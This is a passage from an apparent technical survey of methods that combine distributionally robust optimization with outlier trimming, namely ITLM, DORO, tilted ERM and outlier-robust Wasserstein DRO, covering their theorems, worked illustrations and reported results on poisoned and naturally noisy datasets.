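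|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 10%, random | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| 40%, systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| 10%, systematic | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |

In these runs, the researchers knew the true contamination rate and trimmed 5 percentage points more than that. A worse guess can reduce accuracy. On a small set of handwritten digits with 70% random label errors, ITLM reached 84.5% accuracy with 5 points of extra trimming but only 68.0% with 15 points, compared with 80.9% for ERM. Shen and Sanghavi suggest choosing the fraction by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out data. But if candidates are compared by average accuracy, a rare group will hardly affect the choice.

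In the more striking backdoor experiments, the attacker added a watermark to images from other classes and gave them the target class's label, with 250 poisons in a training set of about 50,000. Under ERM, the four reported attacks had success rates between 96% and 98%. ITLM with τ = 2% reduced these to between 0.1% and 1.3%, and accuracy on ordinary test images fell by at most 0.5 points. The defense performed poorly without the rounds with early stopping. Trimming 2% removes about 1,000 images, so at least three quarters of the discarded images were clean. We can't tell from the small change in average accuracy whether those clean images were disproportionately unusual photographs of some kind.

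How early a network learns an example depends on whether its label agrees with those of most similar examples. This explains why discarding high-loss examples succeeds with label errors, but it also makes the order of learning an unreliable test for poison. Only 56 of the 3,554 Waterbirds training images with a land background show waterbirds, so a network that learns the background first will treat those 56 much as it treats label errors. All examples with a given backdoor trigger, however, may carry the same label, so nothing in the data contradicts the attacker's rule. Whether a network learns that rule early or late should then depend on how many poisoned examples there are and how conspicuous the trigger is.

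Later research supports this caution. Forouzesh and Thiran found that networks also learn difficult but correctly labeled examples late, so late learning is weaker evidence that a label is wrong. In experiments by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, poisons could be about as hard to learn as rare-group examples, which weakens that inference further. The evidence supports relying on early losses to find scattered label errors, but gives much less support for using them against an attacker who can choose how hard the poisons are to learn.

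Shen and Sanghavi's experiment with image generators also shows the difficulty. They trained a generator on a mixture of 70% handwritten digits, which they called clean, and 30% pictures of clothing, which they called bad only because they did not want them. The fraction of digits that the procedure recovered rose from 78% after the first round to 97% after the fifth.

### Trimming as the best case

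Trimming minimizes the average loss over subpopulations of a given size, whereas CVaR maximizes it. Under Huber's contamination model, if only P_train is known, its clean part could be any distribution Q that gives no example more than 1/(1 − ε) times its weight under P_train, because the remainder, (P_train − (1 − ε)Q)/ε, is then a valid distribution of outliers. Each such Q is a (1 − ε)-subpopulation of the data.

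In a sample of n examples, the best case over these subpopulations is the trimmed loss:

1. The weights w_i of Q sum to one, and none exceeds 1/((1 − ε)n).
2. Suppose Q gives some weight to one example while another example with a lower loss is still below the limit. Moving weight to the second example lowers the expected loss.
3. The best Q therefore fills the limit on the lowest-loss examples first. It uses up all the weight after (1 − ε)n examples (assuming this is a whole number).
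4. The expected loss under this Q is the average of the (1 − ε)n lowest losses, which is T_ε(θ).

Assigning the maximum allowed weight to examples from the highest loss downward instead gives CVaR_{1−ε}. In the original illustration, with ε = 4%, the true clean loss must lie between the best case of 0.19 and the worst case of 0.31, whichever four examples are the outliers.

In *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, Jiang and Xie derive this result for least trimmed squares. Distributionally favorable optimization (DFO) is their name for the general rule of choosing the decision that does best under the most favorable distribution in a set. With other sets, DFO reproduces other robust methods, such as Winsorized regression, which replaces the largest squared errors with the largest one below a cutoff instead of dropping them.

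Optimism makes the optimization harder. The maximum of several convex functions is convex, so it has no separate valleys where an algorithm could get stuck, but the minimum may have many. For example, if we look for a center of the numbers 0, 0, 10 and 10 while discarding half of them, both 0 and 10 give a trimmed loss of zero, but the loss rises to 25 at the midpoint between them. Iterative trimming ends at whichever answer is closer to its starting point. Jiang and Xie (2024), in *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, identify this frequent loss of convexity as the distinctive difficulty of DFO.

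Jiang and Xie's case for DFO is mainly about "endogenous" outliers, scenarios whose cost becomes enormous because of the decision itself, rather than planted data. In one example, a planner chooses x ≥ 1, then sees a random number ξ and must pick y between 0 and 10 so that |ξ|·y ≥ x. When ξ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, no permitted y is large enough, and the cost counts as infinite. This happens about 8% of the time if ξ follows a standard normal distribution. A search for extreme values of ξ would miss these scenarios because they lie in the middle of the distribution. DFO that can discard 8% of the probability excludes them and finds a decision with a finite cost of about 3.05.

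But the scenarios that DFO ignores here are genuine and will occur 8% of the time. Whether it should ignore them depends on what happens when no permitted y exists, and the favorable cost leaves that out. Jiang and Xie set aside outliers from faulty measurement or deliberate distortion because they believe preprocessing can easily detect them. That assumption is doubtful for machine learning, where clean-label poisons look almost like ordinary images.

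### The objection that optimism has no justification of its own

In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) object that DFO's robustness is not derived from first principles. DRO has a direct justification. If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss, so a low worst-case loss guarantees a low true loss. The best-case loss is only a lower bound, so it can be low even when the true loss is high. In the reversed illustration, the trimmed loss is 0.22 but the average loss on clean examples is 0.28. Chan and colleagues call the optimistic rule "antithetical to a robust formulation" and point out that the support for it comes from its resemblance to estimators already known to be robust.

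They start instead from a statistical requirement. An adversary changes the true distribution P by at most ε in total variation distance, and the learner receives a sample P̂ from the result. The learner wants a confidence set, a set of distributions that contains P with high probability. Chan and colleagues study this set:

S(P̂) = {P : some Q satisfies KL(P̂, Q) ≤ r and TV(Q, P) ≤ ε}

Q stands for the contaminated distribution from which the sample came. The total variation distance TV allows for contamination, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL allows for chance differences between the sample and its source. The constant r determines the strictness of the guarantee: the probability of missing P should fall faster than about e^(−rn) as n grows. Chan and colleagues prove that any confidence set with this guarantee must contain S(P̂), provided that it varies continuously with the data.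 No such method can therefore be less cautious. (When outcomes are continuous, S(P̂) itself may need a slight enlargement to satisfy the guarantee.)

If P could be any distribution at all, even this smallest set is very large. It includes the sample with a fraction ε of its mass moved to any single point, so the worst-case loss is at least

(1 − ε) × (ERM loss) + ε × (highest possible loss)

This is infinite if the loss is unbounded. With a bounded loss, DRO over this set still gives extra weight to high-loss examples. Chan and colleagues explain that, without any assumption about P, nothing distinguishes an outlier from a genuine example, so a cautious learner cannot reject the outlier.

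The result changes once P must belong to a known family. In one of their examples, 70% of the data lies around 0 and 30% around 5, each part with a standard deviation of 1. The learner knows that the clean distribution is normal with this standard deviation and that ε is 30%. With r = 0, the confidence set contains only means near 0, because a clean mean of 5 would require about 70% contamination. The pessimistic method therefore rejects the outliers without an optimistic step. With r = 0.4, the set also includes means near 5, because this stricter guarantee must allow for the small chance that outliers are overrepresented in the sample.

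Chan and colleagues also compare their set with a confidence interval based on Huber's classical estimator. Their set is never wider than that interval when the clean data are one-dimensional and their distribution has a known symmetric shape, such as the normal, with only its center unknown. They conclude that DRO is cautious toward outliers because it allows arbitrary clean distributions, not because it optimizes for the worst case. However, the restricted set is generally hard to compute with, and they leave open whether one could justify such a family of distributions in practice. It is difficult to see what the family would be for labeled photographs.

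The objection applies only to min–min methods whose optimism rests on resemblance alone. Blanchet and colleagues cite a theorem on resilient distributions that gives a direct guarantee for estimating a mean, and the part of its error bound that comes from contamination does not grow with the number of dimensions. But this theorem, too, depends on assumptions about the clean data, and they leave extending it to other kinds of contamination to future research.

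### Restricting the worst case to well-behaved distributions

Chan and colleagues' main examples restrict the clean distribution to a parametric family. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, reach a similar conclusion with a weaker restriction. They observe that plain DRO magnifies outliers because the worst distribution typically moves outlying points even further out. DRO resists outliers if the worst case ranges only over a set G of well-behaved distributions. With infinite data, this restricted version is the best possible estimator by their framework's worst-case standard.

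For estimating a mean, G can be the set of resilient distributions, for which deleting any small fraction of the mass moves the mean by at most ρ. A sample with 96 values at 0 and four at 1,000 has a mean of 40, and deleting the four large values moves it to 0. If ρ is 1, no distribution in G can match this sample, so the worst case cannot include the four values at their full weight.

Suppose the true distribution and a candidate both lie in G and within ε of the observed distribution. They are then within 2ε of each other, so deleting a fraction 2ε from each can leave the same distribution. If resilience holds for deletions of that size, each deletion moves the mean by at most ρ. The two original means therefore differ by at most 2ρ, wherever the adversary put the outliers.

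Zhu and colleagues extend the idea to other tasks with two conditions on the clean distribution. First, its best parameters must still do well after any fraction ε of the data is deleted. Second, any parameters that do well after such a deletion must also do well on the full distribution. These conditions hold under common assumptions about tails and moments, so the clean data need not be normally distributed.

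Deleting examples can also leave a rare group unprotected, and whether the second condition rules this out depends on the goal. If the goal is a low average loss, the condition can hold even when the deletion removes an entire small group, because the group adds little to the average as long as its losses are moderate. If the goal is a low loss on the worst group, and that group's share is no larger than ε, the deletion can remove all evidence about it. Parameters that do well on the remaining data may then do arbitrarily badly on the missing group, so the condition fails unless a further assumption connects the group to the rest of the data.

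## Trimming first and then optimizing for the worst case

If outliers have the highest losses and rare groups have the next highest, a method can discard the outliers and still give the rare groups extra weight. Zhai and colleagues built DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization) on this idea. Hashimoto and colleagues had left open whether one algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers, and Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a positive answer.

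### DORO's risk

DORO assumes Huber's contamination model, so the learner doesn't know which part of the training distribution P_train is clean. DORO therefore considers every distribution P′ that could be the clean part, computes the model's DRO risk on each, and takes the smallest:

DORO risk(θ) = min_{P′} { DRO risk(θ; P′) : P_train = (1 − ε)P′ + ε·P̃′ for some P̃′ }

For a fixed model, the minimizing P′ treats the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses as outliers and leaves them out. The DRO risk is then the expected loss under the worst-case test distribution around P′. If the DRO risk is CVaR, this is the average loss over the fraction α of the remaining examples with the highest losses. This version, CVaR-DORO, becomes ordinary CVaR when ε = 0 and the trimmed loss when α = 1.

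In the illustration with 100 training examples, DORO with ε = 0.04 and α = 0.10 drops the four poisons and averages over the worst 9.6 of the other 96 examples, which are the six rare examples and 3.6 common ones. The risk is (6 × 1.5 + 3.6 × 0.1)/9.6, or about 0.98, which is exactly the CVaR of the clean data.

In the reversed case, where the rare examples have the higher losses, DORO drops four of the six rare examples. The worst 9.6 of the rest are two rare examples, four poisons and 3.6 common ones, with a risk of (2 × 3.0 + 4 × 1.5 + 3.6 × 0.1)/9.6, or about 1.29. The CVaR of the clean data is 1.91, so DORO makes the model look much better than it is. The weights compare with those of the earlier methods as follows:

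| Method | Rare group, original | Poisons, original | Rare group, reversed | Poisons, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 6% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Trimming 4% | 6.3% | 0% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| CVaR-DORO | 62.5% | 0% | 20.8% | 41.7% |

DORO gives the best weights in the original case. In the reversed case, it gives the rare group about a third of the weight that CVaR does, and it gives the poisons slightly more weight than CVaR does. The method depends on outliers having higher losses than rare examples.

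DORO also does not lower the maximum total weight that outliers can receive. Each example's weight is at most 1/(α(1 − ε)n), so outliers can receive up to ε/(α(1 − ε)) of the total, slightly more than the ε/α possible under CVaR. Poisons that escape ordinary trimming keep about the same weight as under ERM. But DORO gives the most weight to examples just below the cutoff, so an attacker who can keep the poisons' losses there gains far more than under ordinary trimming.

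The outcome is more extreme with χ²-DRO as the inner risk, because its radius for α = 0.10 allows all the weight to fall on about 1.2% of the data. In the reversed case, the two surviving rare examples therefore get all the weight. If ε were 0.06, DORO would drop all six rare examples and the poisons would get all the weight.

### The training algorithm

Zhai and colleagues apply the idea to one small batch of data at a time:

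1. Draw a batch of n training examples and compute their losses under the current model.
2. Sort the examples by loss and set aside the εn with the highest losses, rounding down.
3. Find the threshold η that minimizes the dual form of the DRO risk on the rest.
4. Hold η fixed and take one gradient step on θ to lower the same expression.
5. Repeat with a new batch.

Step 3 searches over a single number, so it adds little computation. Unlike the researchers' own procedure for cleaning COMPAS, the algorithm does not need to retrain the model after each round of trimming. An example that it sets aside can return in a later pass if its loss has fallen. The algorithm can also handle streaming data.

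However, the algorithm sets aside the same number of examples from every batch, while the number of outliers varies. In the best-performing setup for CelebA, the batches had 400 images and ε was 0.005, so the algorithm set aside two images each time. If 0.5% of the images were outliers, scattered at random, about a third of the batches would contain three or more. Even if outliers always had the highest losses, some would remain in those batches, and CVaR would give them the maximum weight. In the 40% of batches with at most one outlier, the algorithm would set aside at least one clean image.

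### What the theorems guarantee

Let θ̂ be the model with the lowest DORO risk. Zhai and colleagues prove that its CVaR on the clean data is close to the best possible, if its loss has a bounded 2k-th moment there, E_P[ℓ(θ̂; z)^(2k)] = σ^(2k):

CVaR_α(θ̂; P) − min_θ CVaR_α(θ; P) ≤ C · σ · ε^(1 − 1/(2k))

The constant C depends on α and k. A bound with a larger k rules out more of the very large losses and gives a smaller error. At ε = 0.01, the last factor is 0.10 for k = 1 and 0.03 for k = 2, and it approaches 0.01 as k grows. For χ²-DORO the exponent is only 1/2 − 1/(2k), so the factor for k = 2 is 0.32 at the same ε.

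The proof for CVaR has four steps:

1. The true clean distribution P is one of the candidates for P′. A model's DORO risk therefore never exceeds its CVaR on P.
2. Every candidate P′ overlaps heavily with P, because each makes up a share 1 − ε of the same training distribution. The total variation distance between them is at most ε/(1 − ε).
3. The moment bound limits how much CVaR can differ between two distributions that are this close. A model's CVaR on P therefore exceeds its DORO risk by at most an error term, which is proportional to 1/α.
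4. Since θ̂ has the lowest DORO risk, its CVaR on P is at most the lowest DORO risk plus the error term. By step 1, this is at most the lowest CVaR on P plus the error term.

None of these steps requires outliers to have higher losses than rare examples. The theorem holds even when they don't, because its error term is large enough to cover the resulting error. In the reversed illustration, the clean CVaR exceeds the DORO risk by 0.62, while the error term for k = 1 is about 3.1.

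A second theorem gives a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this dependence on ε under the same assumptions. Its proof uses a choice between two models. Let ε = 0.01 and α = 0.10. Model A has a loss of 10 on 1% of the training data and zero on the rest, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on everything. If the 1% are genuine, A has a CVaR of 10 × 0.01/0.10 = 1, so B is better by 0.5. If they are outliers, A has a CVaR of zero on the clean data and is better by 0.5. The training distribution is the same either way, so a learner that sees nothing else must risk choosing the model that is worse by 0.5. Even unlimited data of the same kind would not help it distinguish a rare group from poison.

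The third theorem concerns the worst group directly. If α is the share of the smallest group and the average squared loss on clean data is at most σ² for every model, then

worst-group risk ≤ max{ 3 × DORO risk, (3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)) }

With α = ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the second term is about 30. A two-class model that gives each class a probability of 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69 on every example, so a bound of 30 is not useful. To bring the second term down to 0.69, ε would have to be about five in a million, which is less than one image in the CelebA training set.

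Assuming lighter tails helps only up to a point. Even if the loss is bounded, the error term in the first theorem is about ε/α times the bound, which is uninformative once outliers are as common as the smallest group. So the guarantees are useful mainly when outliers are much rarer than the people or cases DRO is supposed to protect.

### Results with natural noise

Zhai and colleagues compared ERM, DRO and DORO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. They ran each method ten times, or five on CivilComments, and tuned α and ε for worst-group accuracy. They also used group labels in the validation data to pick the best model from each run. The table shows worst-group test accuracy with 95% confidence intervals:

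| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 53.9 ± 2.0% | 64.6 ± 2.5% |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3% | 66.4 ± 2.3% | 63.9 ± 4.4% |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1% | 72.2 ± 3.1% | 68.0 ± 2.1% |
| χ²-DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6% | 67.8 ± 3.2% | 65.6 ± 1.5% |
| χ²-DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1% | 68.3 ± 1.8% | 67.2 ± 2.5% |

DORO had a higher mean than DRO in all six comparisons, but the evidence is stronger in some than in others. On COMPAS, the gains over DRO are clear, though DORO beat ERM by less than half a point. On CelebA, CVaR-DORO gained almost six points over CVaR, and their intervals narrowly avoid overlapping. χ²-DORO's gain on CelebA is well within the uncertainty, and on CivilComments all five intervals overlap.

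Average accuracy on CelebA rose from 82.8% with CVaR to 92.9% with CVaR-DORO, close to ERM's 95.0%. The researchers say DORO consistently improves both average and worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy on CelebA was lower with χ²-DORO (82.2%) than with χ²-DRO (83.9%).

The comparison on CelebA also depends on α, because the best value was 0.1 for CVaR and 0.2 for CVaR-DORO. With α = 0.2, CVaR reached a worst-group accuracy of only 49.9%, so setting aside two images in every 400 raised it by 22 points. Part of this surprisingly large gain may come from picking the best checkpoint from a fluctuating run. The worst-group theorem also doesn't apply to the model that did best, because its α of 0.2 is more than 20 times the share of the smallest group.

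DORO made training steadier but did not remove the fluctuations. The next table gives the standard deviation of test accuracy over the course of training on CelebA, in percentage points:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| CVaR-DORO | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| χ²-DRO | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| χ²-DORO | 1.6 | 13.0 |

All these tests used the datasets with their existing errors and no added poison. The researchers did not know which examples were outliers, so they could not check whether DORO was setting aside the right ones. The results are moderate evidence that DORO handles natural noise better than DRO does, especially with CVaR, but they don't show how it would perform against an attacker who adapts to the method.

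### Whether training reaches the minimum

The first theorem concerns the model with the lowest DORO risk, but the algorithm may not find it. Li and colleagues object that the algorithm has no guarantee on its error or running time. It is therefore unclear whether any algorithm can provably approximate the lowest-risk model, let alone efficiently.

They also criticize the theorems for relying on unconventional assumptions, which keep the results from reducing to the standard guarantees for outlier-robust learning when there is no shift. One such assumption may be the moment bound in the first theorem, which applies to the loss of the fitted model θ̂, whereas standard results make assumptions about the data. This objection is about what one can prove from DORO's formula. The formula itself passes the two checks that Li and colleagues propose, since it becomes the trimmed loss when there is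 no shift and ordinary DRO when there are no outliers.

Zhai and colleagues conceded part of this in their original paper, noting that the minimizer is generally hard to find for neural networks. They modeled their algorithm on iterative trimming, which Shen and Sanghavi had proved converges for a few simple problems. But those proofs cover training that minimizes the average loss of the kept examples, whereas DORO gives most of the weight to the hardest kept examples.

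The DORO risk can itself favor the wrong model, so better optimization would not solve every problem. In Waterbirds, a model that classifies by background alone has its highest losses on the 240 training images where the background is misleading. If ε were slightly above 5%, DORO would discard all of them, and the model would classify every remaining image correctly. Its DORO risk could then be close to zero, even though it would misclassify every waterbird on land.

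Zhai's thesis, written before this criticism, presents DORO as the remedy for DRO's sensitivity to outliers. But Zhai also warns in it that "heuristic methods such as reweighting samples usually do not work as expected" under distribution shift. The thesis's theorem that reweighting has no effect on very wide networks does not cover DORO, because it requires every weight to stay positive and DORO can keep an example's weight at zero.

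### Tilting the losses

Tilted empirical risk minimization, which Tian Li and others proposed in 2021, replaces the sharp cutoffs of trimming and CVaR with a smooth change in the weights. It minimizes

R_t(θ) = (1/t) · log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(t · ℓ(θ; z_i)) )

The gradient of this objective weights each example in proportion to exp(t·ℓ). A positive t gives more weight to examples with high losses, as DRO does, and a negative t gives them less, as trimming does. The objective approaches the ordinary average loss as t approaches zero, and the highest loss in the data as t grows large. In the illustration, t = 1 gives the poisons 39% of the weight and the rare group 13%, while t = −1 gives the poisons 0.2% and the rare group 1.6%.

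A single tilt therefore has to choose between the two aims. With group labels, one can combine them by tilting at two levels: a negative value s within each group, to suppress outliers, and a positive value t across groups, to favor the group that does worst. If R_{s,g} is the tilted loss of group g, which has n_g examples, the combined objective is

(1/t) · log( Σ_g (n_g/n) · exp(t · R_{s,g}(θ)) )

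Suppose the four poisons in the illustration carry the rare group's label, and let s = −2 and t = 2. Within that group, the poisons get about 3% of the weight. The group gets 75% of the total weight, so the rare examples get about 72% and the poisons get 2.4%. Worst-case group DRO would give the poisons 40%.

In the reversed case, the same settings give the poisons 75% of the total weight and the rare examples less than 6%. Tilting at two levels avoids hard cutoffs, but it relies on the same assumption as DORO about which examples have higher losses. It also needs group labels, which DORO's training objective does not use.

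### Later methods that filter and then reweight

Later work has combined filtering with other forms of DRO. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) replaces the single worst distribution with a Bayesian average over many distributions that might have produced the data. The weights come from a Dirichlet process, a standard Bayesian model for an unknown distribution. The average is a mixture of the observed data and a prior guess, and the data count for more as the sample grows. The objective also penalizes uncertainty about which distribution is right, based on a model from economics. To handle outliers, the method filters out poorly fitting observations during training. A rare group can fit poorly too, so this step has the same ambiguity as DORO.

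Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extend the approach to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. Their objective has the same nested form as DORO:

min_θ min_{q′} max_q L(q, θ), with q′_i ≤ 1/((1 − ε)n) and q_i ≤ q′_i/α

Here q′ and q are sets of weights on the n examples, and each set sums to one. The minimum over q′ determines which examples count as clean, and the maximum over q moves weight to the hardest of these. Kim and colleagues prove that when the loss is a weighted sum over examples, the best weights for a fixed model come from exact trimming followed by CVaR, so their method includes CVaR-DORO as a special case. They also mention an independent method for such losses, the nested DRO of Huang, Lei and Shi (2026).

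Survival models often use a loss that is not a simple sum. In the Cox model, the term for a patient who dies compares that patient's predicted risk with the risks of everyone still under observation at the time. Changing one patient's weight therefore affects the terms of other patients, and sorting individual losses no longer gives the best weights. The algorithm instead repeats three updates:

1. It increases the weights q of patients where extra weight would raise the total loss most, up to their limits q′_i/α.
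2. For patients at their limit, it estimates how much a higher limit would raise the loss. It then lowers q′ for those with the largest estimates, which reduces their limits.
3. After several rounds of these two updates, it takes a gradient step on the model using the weights q.

Kim and colleagues include a local convergence analysis. That partly addresses the lack of guarantees in this family of methods, but a local result does not show that training finds the best model overall.

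A simulation used 3,000 training examples, with 90% from one group, 8% from another and 2% outliers. The researchers measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. Random guessing gives a C-index of 0.5. An ordinary Cox model scored about 0.55 on the worse group. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the new method reached about 0.70 and trained steadily. With the same α but no trimming, its performance fluctuated widely.

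The researchers then used two medical datasets, METABRIC on breast cancer and FLC on survival in the general population, and contaminated the training data with artificial outliers. The table gives the average C-index on the worst group over ten runs, in the setting where the researchers tuned the robust methods on the worst 10% of validation losses, without group labels:

| Method | METABRIC, linear | METABRIC, network | FLC, linear | FLC, network |
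|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Cox model | 0.501 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.623 |
| Outlier-robust Cox model | 0.562 | 0.545 | 0.611 | 0.602 |
| χ²-DRO | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.626 | 0.624 |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.613 | 0.585 | 0.631 | 0.630 |

On METABRIC, the combined method outperformed either kind of robustness alone by about 0.04. On FLC, its advantage over χ²-DRO was at most 0.006, much less than the standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs, and the combined method predicted survival probabilities less accurately than the standard Cox model.

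These experiments go further than the original tests of DORO because the researchers knew which training examples they had corrupted. But the outliers were easy for the method to handle. The researchers took the patients with the highest predicted risk, 2% of the training set for linear models and 5% for networks, and gave them new survival times based on inverted risks. A model that fits the other patients should therefore have very high losses on these. In the simulation, too, the outliers follow a pattern opposite to the majority's, while the smaller group shares part of the majority's pattern. A stronger test would use outliers with lower losses than the smaller group, because trimming first does the most harm in that case.

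## Using distance between examples instead of their loss

DORO and related methods use losses to decide which examples to discard. Another family of methods uses the distances between examples, and can therefore detect a poisoned example that lies far from all the others, even if the model fits it well.

### Wasserstein DRO and distant outliers

The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of moving the mass of one distribution so that it becomes another. If the cost is plain distance, moving 10% of the mass by 3 units costs 0.3. This version is called W_1. Wasserstein DRO takes the worst case over all distributions within a radius ρ of the training sample P̂:

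min_θ max_{Q: W_1(P̂, Q) ≤ ρ} E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)]

CVaR and χ²-DRO only change the weights of existing training examples. The adversary in Wasserstein DRO can also move examples to places where the training data have none, so Wasserstein DRO is a natural model of small changes in the inputs.

For many linear models, the worst case has a simple form. Suppose the loss is convex, depends on the input x only through θ·x, and changes at most ζ times as fast as θ·x (it is "ζ-Lipschitz"). Suppose also that the adversary can move inputs but cannot change labels. Li and colleagues use an earlier result that the worst case around a distribution P is then the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the parameters:

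max_{Q: W_1(P, Q) ≤ ρ} E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] = E_P[ℓ(θ; z)] + ρζ‖θ‖

Moving an input by a distance s changes θ·x by at most s‖θ‖, so it raises the loss by at most sζ‖θ‖. The average movement is at most ρ, so the average loss rises by at most ρζ‖θ‖. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this limit by moving a little mass a long way in the direction where the loss is steepest.

Wasserstein DRO for these models therefore keeps each training example at its ordinary weight of 1/n and does not amplify high losses. In the illustration with 100 training examples, the four poisons have 4% of the weight, as under ERM, compared with 40% under CVaR with α = 0.10.

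It is still vulnerable to outliers with distant inputs. In a linear model, an example's influence on θ grows with the length of its input, so one example at a distance of 1,000 can have as much influence as 1,000 examples at a distance of 1. Distant outliers also undermine the guarantee, which holds only if the ambiguity set contains the clean distribution. Suppose 96 clean examples lie at 0 and four outliers lie at 1,000. Turning this sample into the clean distribution means moving 4% of the mass by 1,000, so the radius must be at least 40. But that radius also lets the adversary move every example by 40, and the penalty becomes so large that training pushes θ towards zero. With a smaller radius, a low worst-case loss doesn't guarantee a low loss on the clean data.

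### Leaving out part of the mass

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, replace the Wasserstein distance with one that can ignore a fraction ε of the mass:

W_1^ε(P̂, Q) = min { W_1(P′, Q) : TV(P′, P̂) ≤ ε }

Taking the minimum removes the mass that adds most to the distance and measures the distance for what remains. In the example above, removing the four outliers reduces the distance to the clean distribution from 40 to zero, and it would still be zero if they were farther away.

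This change is not enough by itself, because an adversary who can move a fraction ε of the mass for free can put it wherever the loss is highest. Like Zhu and colleagues, Nietert and colleagues therefore restrict the worst case to a set G of distributions that satisfy an assumption about the clean data:

min_θ max { E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] : Q ∈ G and W_1^ε(P̂, Q) ≤ ρ }

The main choice for G is the set of distributions with a variance of at most 1 in every direction. Under this limit, 4% of the mass can lie about 5 units from the rest, but not 1,000, because a gap of 5 units contributes a variance of 0.04 × 0.96 × 5² = 0.96.

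The guarantee concerns excess risk, the amount by which the trained model's expected loss on the clean distribution exceeds the lowest possible. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss, now measured with respect to the whole example, and d is the number of dimensions, then

excess risk ≤ C · L · (ρ + √(dε))

for some constant C. The proof compares the trained model θ̂ with the best model θ*:

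1. The clean distribution P is in the ambiguity set, so the expected loss of θ̂ on P is at most its worst-case loss.
2. Training minimizes the worst-case loss, so that of θ̂ is no higher than that of θ*.
3. Any other distribution in the set is close to P once one ignores a fraction 2ε of the mass. Because both have limited variance, the ignored mass cannot be very far away, so their ordinary Wasserstein distance is at most of order ρ + √(dε).
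4. Moving from P to any such distribution therefore raises the expected loss of θ* by at most L times this distance.

The bound depends on how sharply the best model's loss varies, but not on the losses of other models. Nietert and colleagues also prove that, in general, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. But if the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the data, √(dε) becomes √(kε). In linear regression k is 1, because the loss depends only on the difference between θ·x and y. At ε = 1% and d = 10,000, this reduces the contamination term from 10 to 0.1.

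Sampling error is harder to reduce. The radius must also cover the distance between a finite clean sample and the distribution it came from. This distance can be of order √d · n^(−1/d) for n examples in d dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving it takes 1,024 times as much data.

### Computation and a first test

The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but Nietert and colleagues reduce it to a minimum over two numbers and a CVaR. They first compute a rough center z₀ by trimming extreme values from each coordinate and averaging the rest. They then assume a limit σ² on the mean squared distance of clean examples from z₀. For a slightly modified version of the distance, the worst-case loss is

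min_{λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0} { λ₁σ² + λ₂ρ + CVaR_{1−ε}[ max_ξ ( ℓ(θ; ξ) − λ₁‖ξ − z₀‖² − λ₂‖ξ − z‖ ) ] }

The adversary replaces each training example z with the point ξ that gives the highest score. λ₂ penalizes ξ's distance from z, and λ₁ penalizes its distance from the center. CVaR_{1−ε} averages all the scores except the lowest fraction ε. When σ is infinite, ε = 0 and λ₁ = 0, the expression becomes the standard one for Wasserstein DRO. For some losses, including the absolute error in linear regression, the whole problem is a convex program that standard software can solve.

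The main experiments used linear regression with the absolute error. The researchers corrupted 10% of the examples by multiplying the input by C and the correct output by −C². They also added 0.1 to every output as a small perturbation. The corrupted examples therefore follow a different rule, y = −C θ*·x. With unlimited data, this rule has a lower average absolute error than the true rule when C exceeds 9. The corrupted rule's error on clean examples grows with C, so standard Wasserstein DRO can do arbitrarily badly.

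With C = 8, ten dimensions and 10 to 100 examples, the new method had low excess risk when the researchers set its ε to the true corruption rate or twice that. Another test, with C = 100 and up to 40 dimensions, compared limiting the variance in each direction with limiting the total variance. These tests support the theory, but only for small problems with extreme outliers. The researchers measured excess risk on the uncorrupted version of the training sample, so the results do not show how well the models generalize.

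Nietert and colleagues show that choosing parameters to match their bounds efficiently requires at least rough outside knowledge of the size of the small perturbations and of either ε or the variance limit.

Unbalanced optimal transport is a softer way to leave out mass. It lets mass be removed instead of moved, but each unit removed adds to the distance. If each unit added 10, the four outliers at 1,000 would add 0.4 to the distance instead of 40. Wang, Shen, Zavlanos and Johansson built a DRO method on this idea in 2024. According to Li and colleagues, it also subtracts a penalty, based on prior knowledge, from the loss of examples likely to be contaminated. The method was more robust in experiments than standard Wasserstein DRO and the 2023 method, but it came without an explicit bound on the estimation error.

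### Robust averages inside the training algorithm

Li and colleagues model contamination and shift separately. They aim to minimize the worst-case loss over distributions within distance ρ of the clean distribution P, although the learner sees only corrupted data. For the linear models described above, this means minimizing the average clean loss plus a penalty, ρζ‖θ‖. The penalty does not depend on the data, so the remaining task is to minimize the average clean loss despite the outliers.

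Their algorithm turns this task into repeated estimation of a mean. A convex loss ℓ_y(t), where t = θ·x is the model's prediction, equals the maximum over v of v·t − ℓ*_y(v). Here ℓ*_y is a function, called the convex conjugate, that depends on the loss and the label but not on the input. The best v is the slope of the loss at t, so it never exceeds ζ in size. The problem becomes

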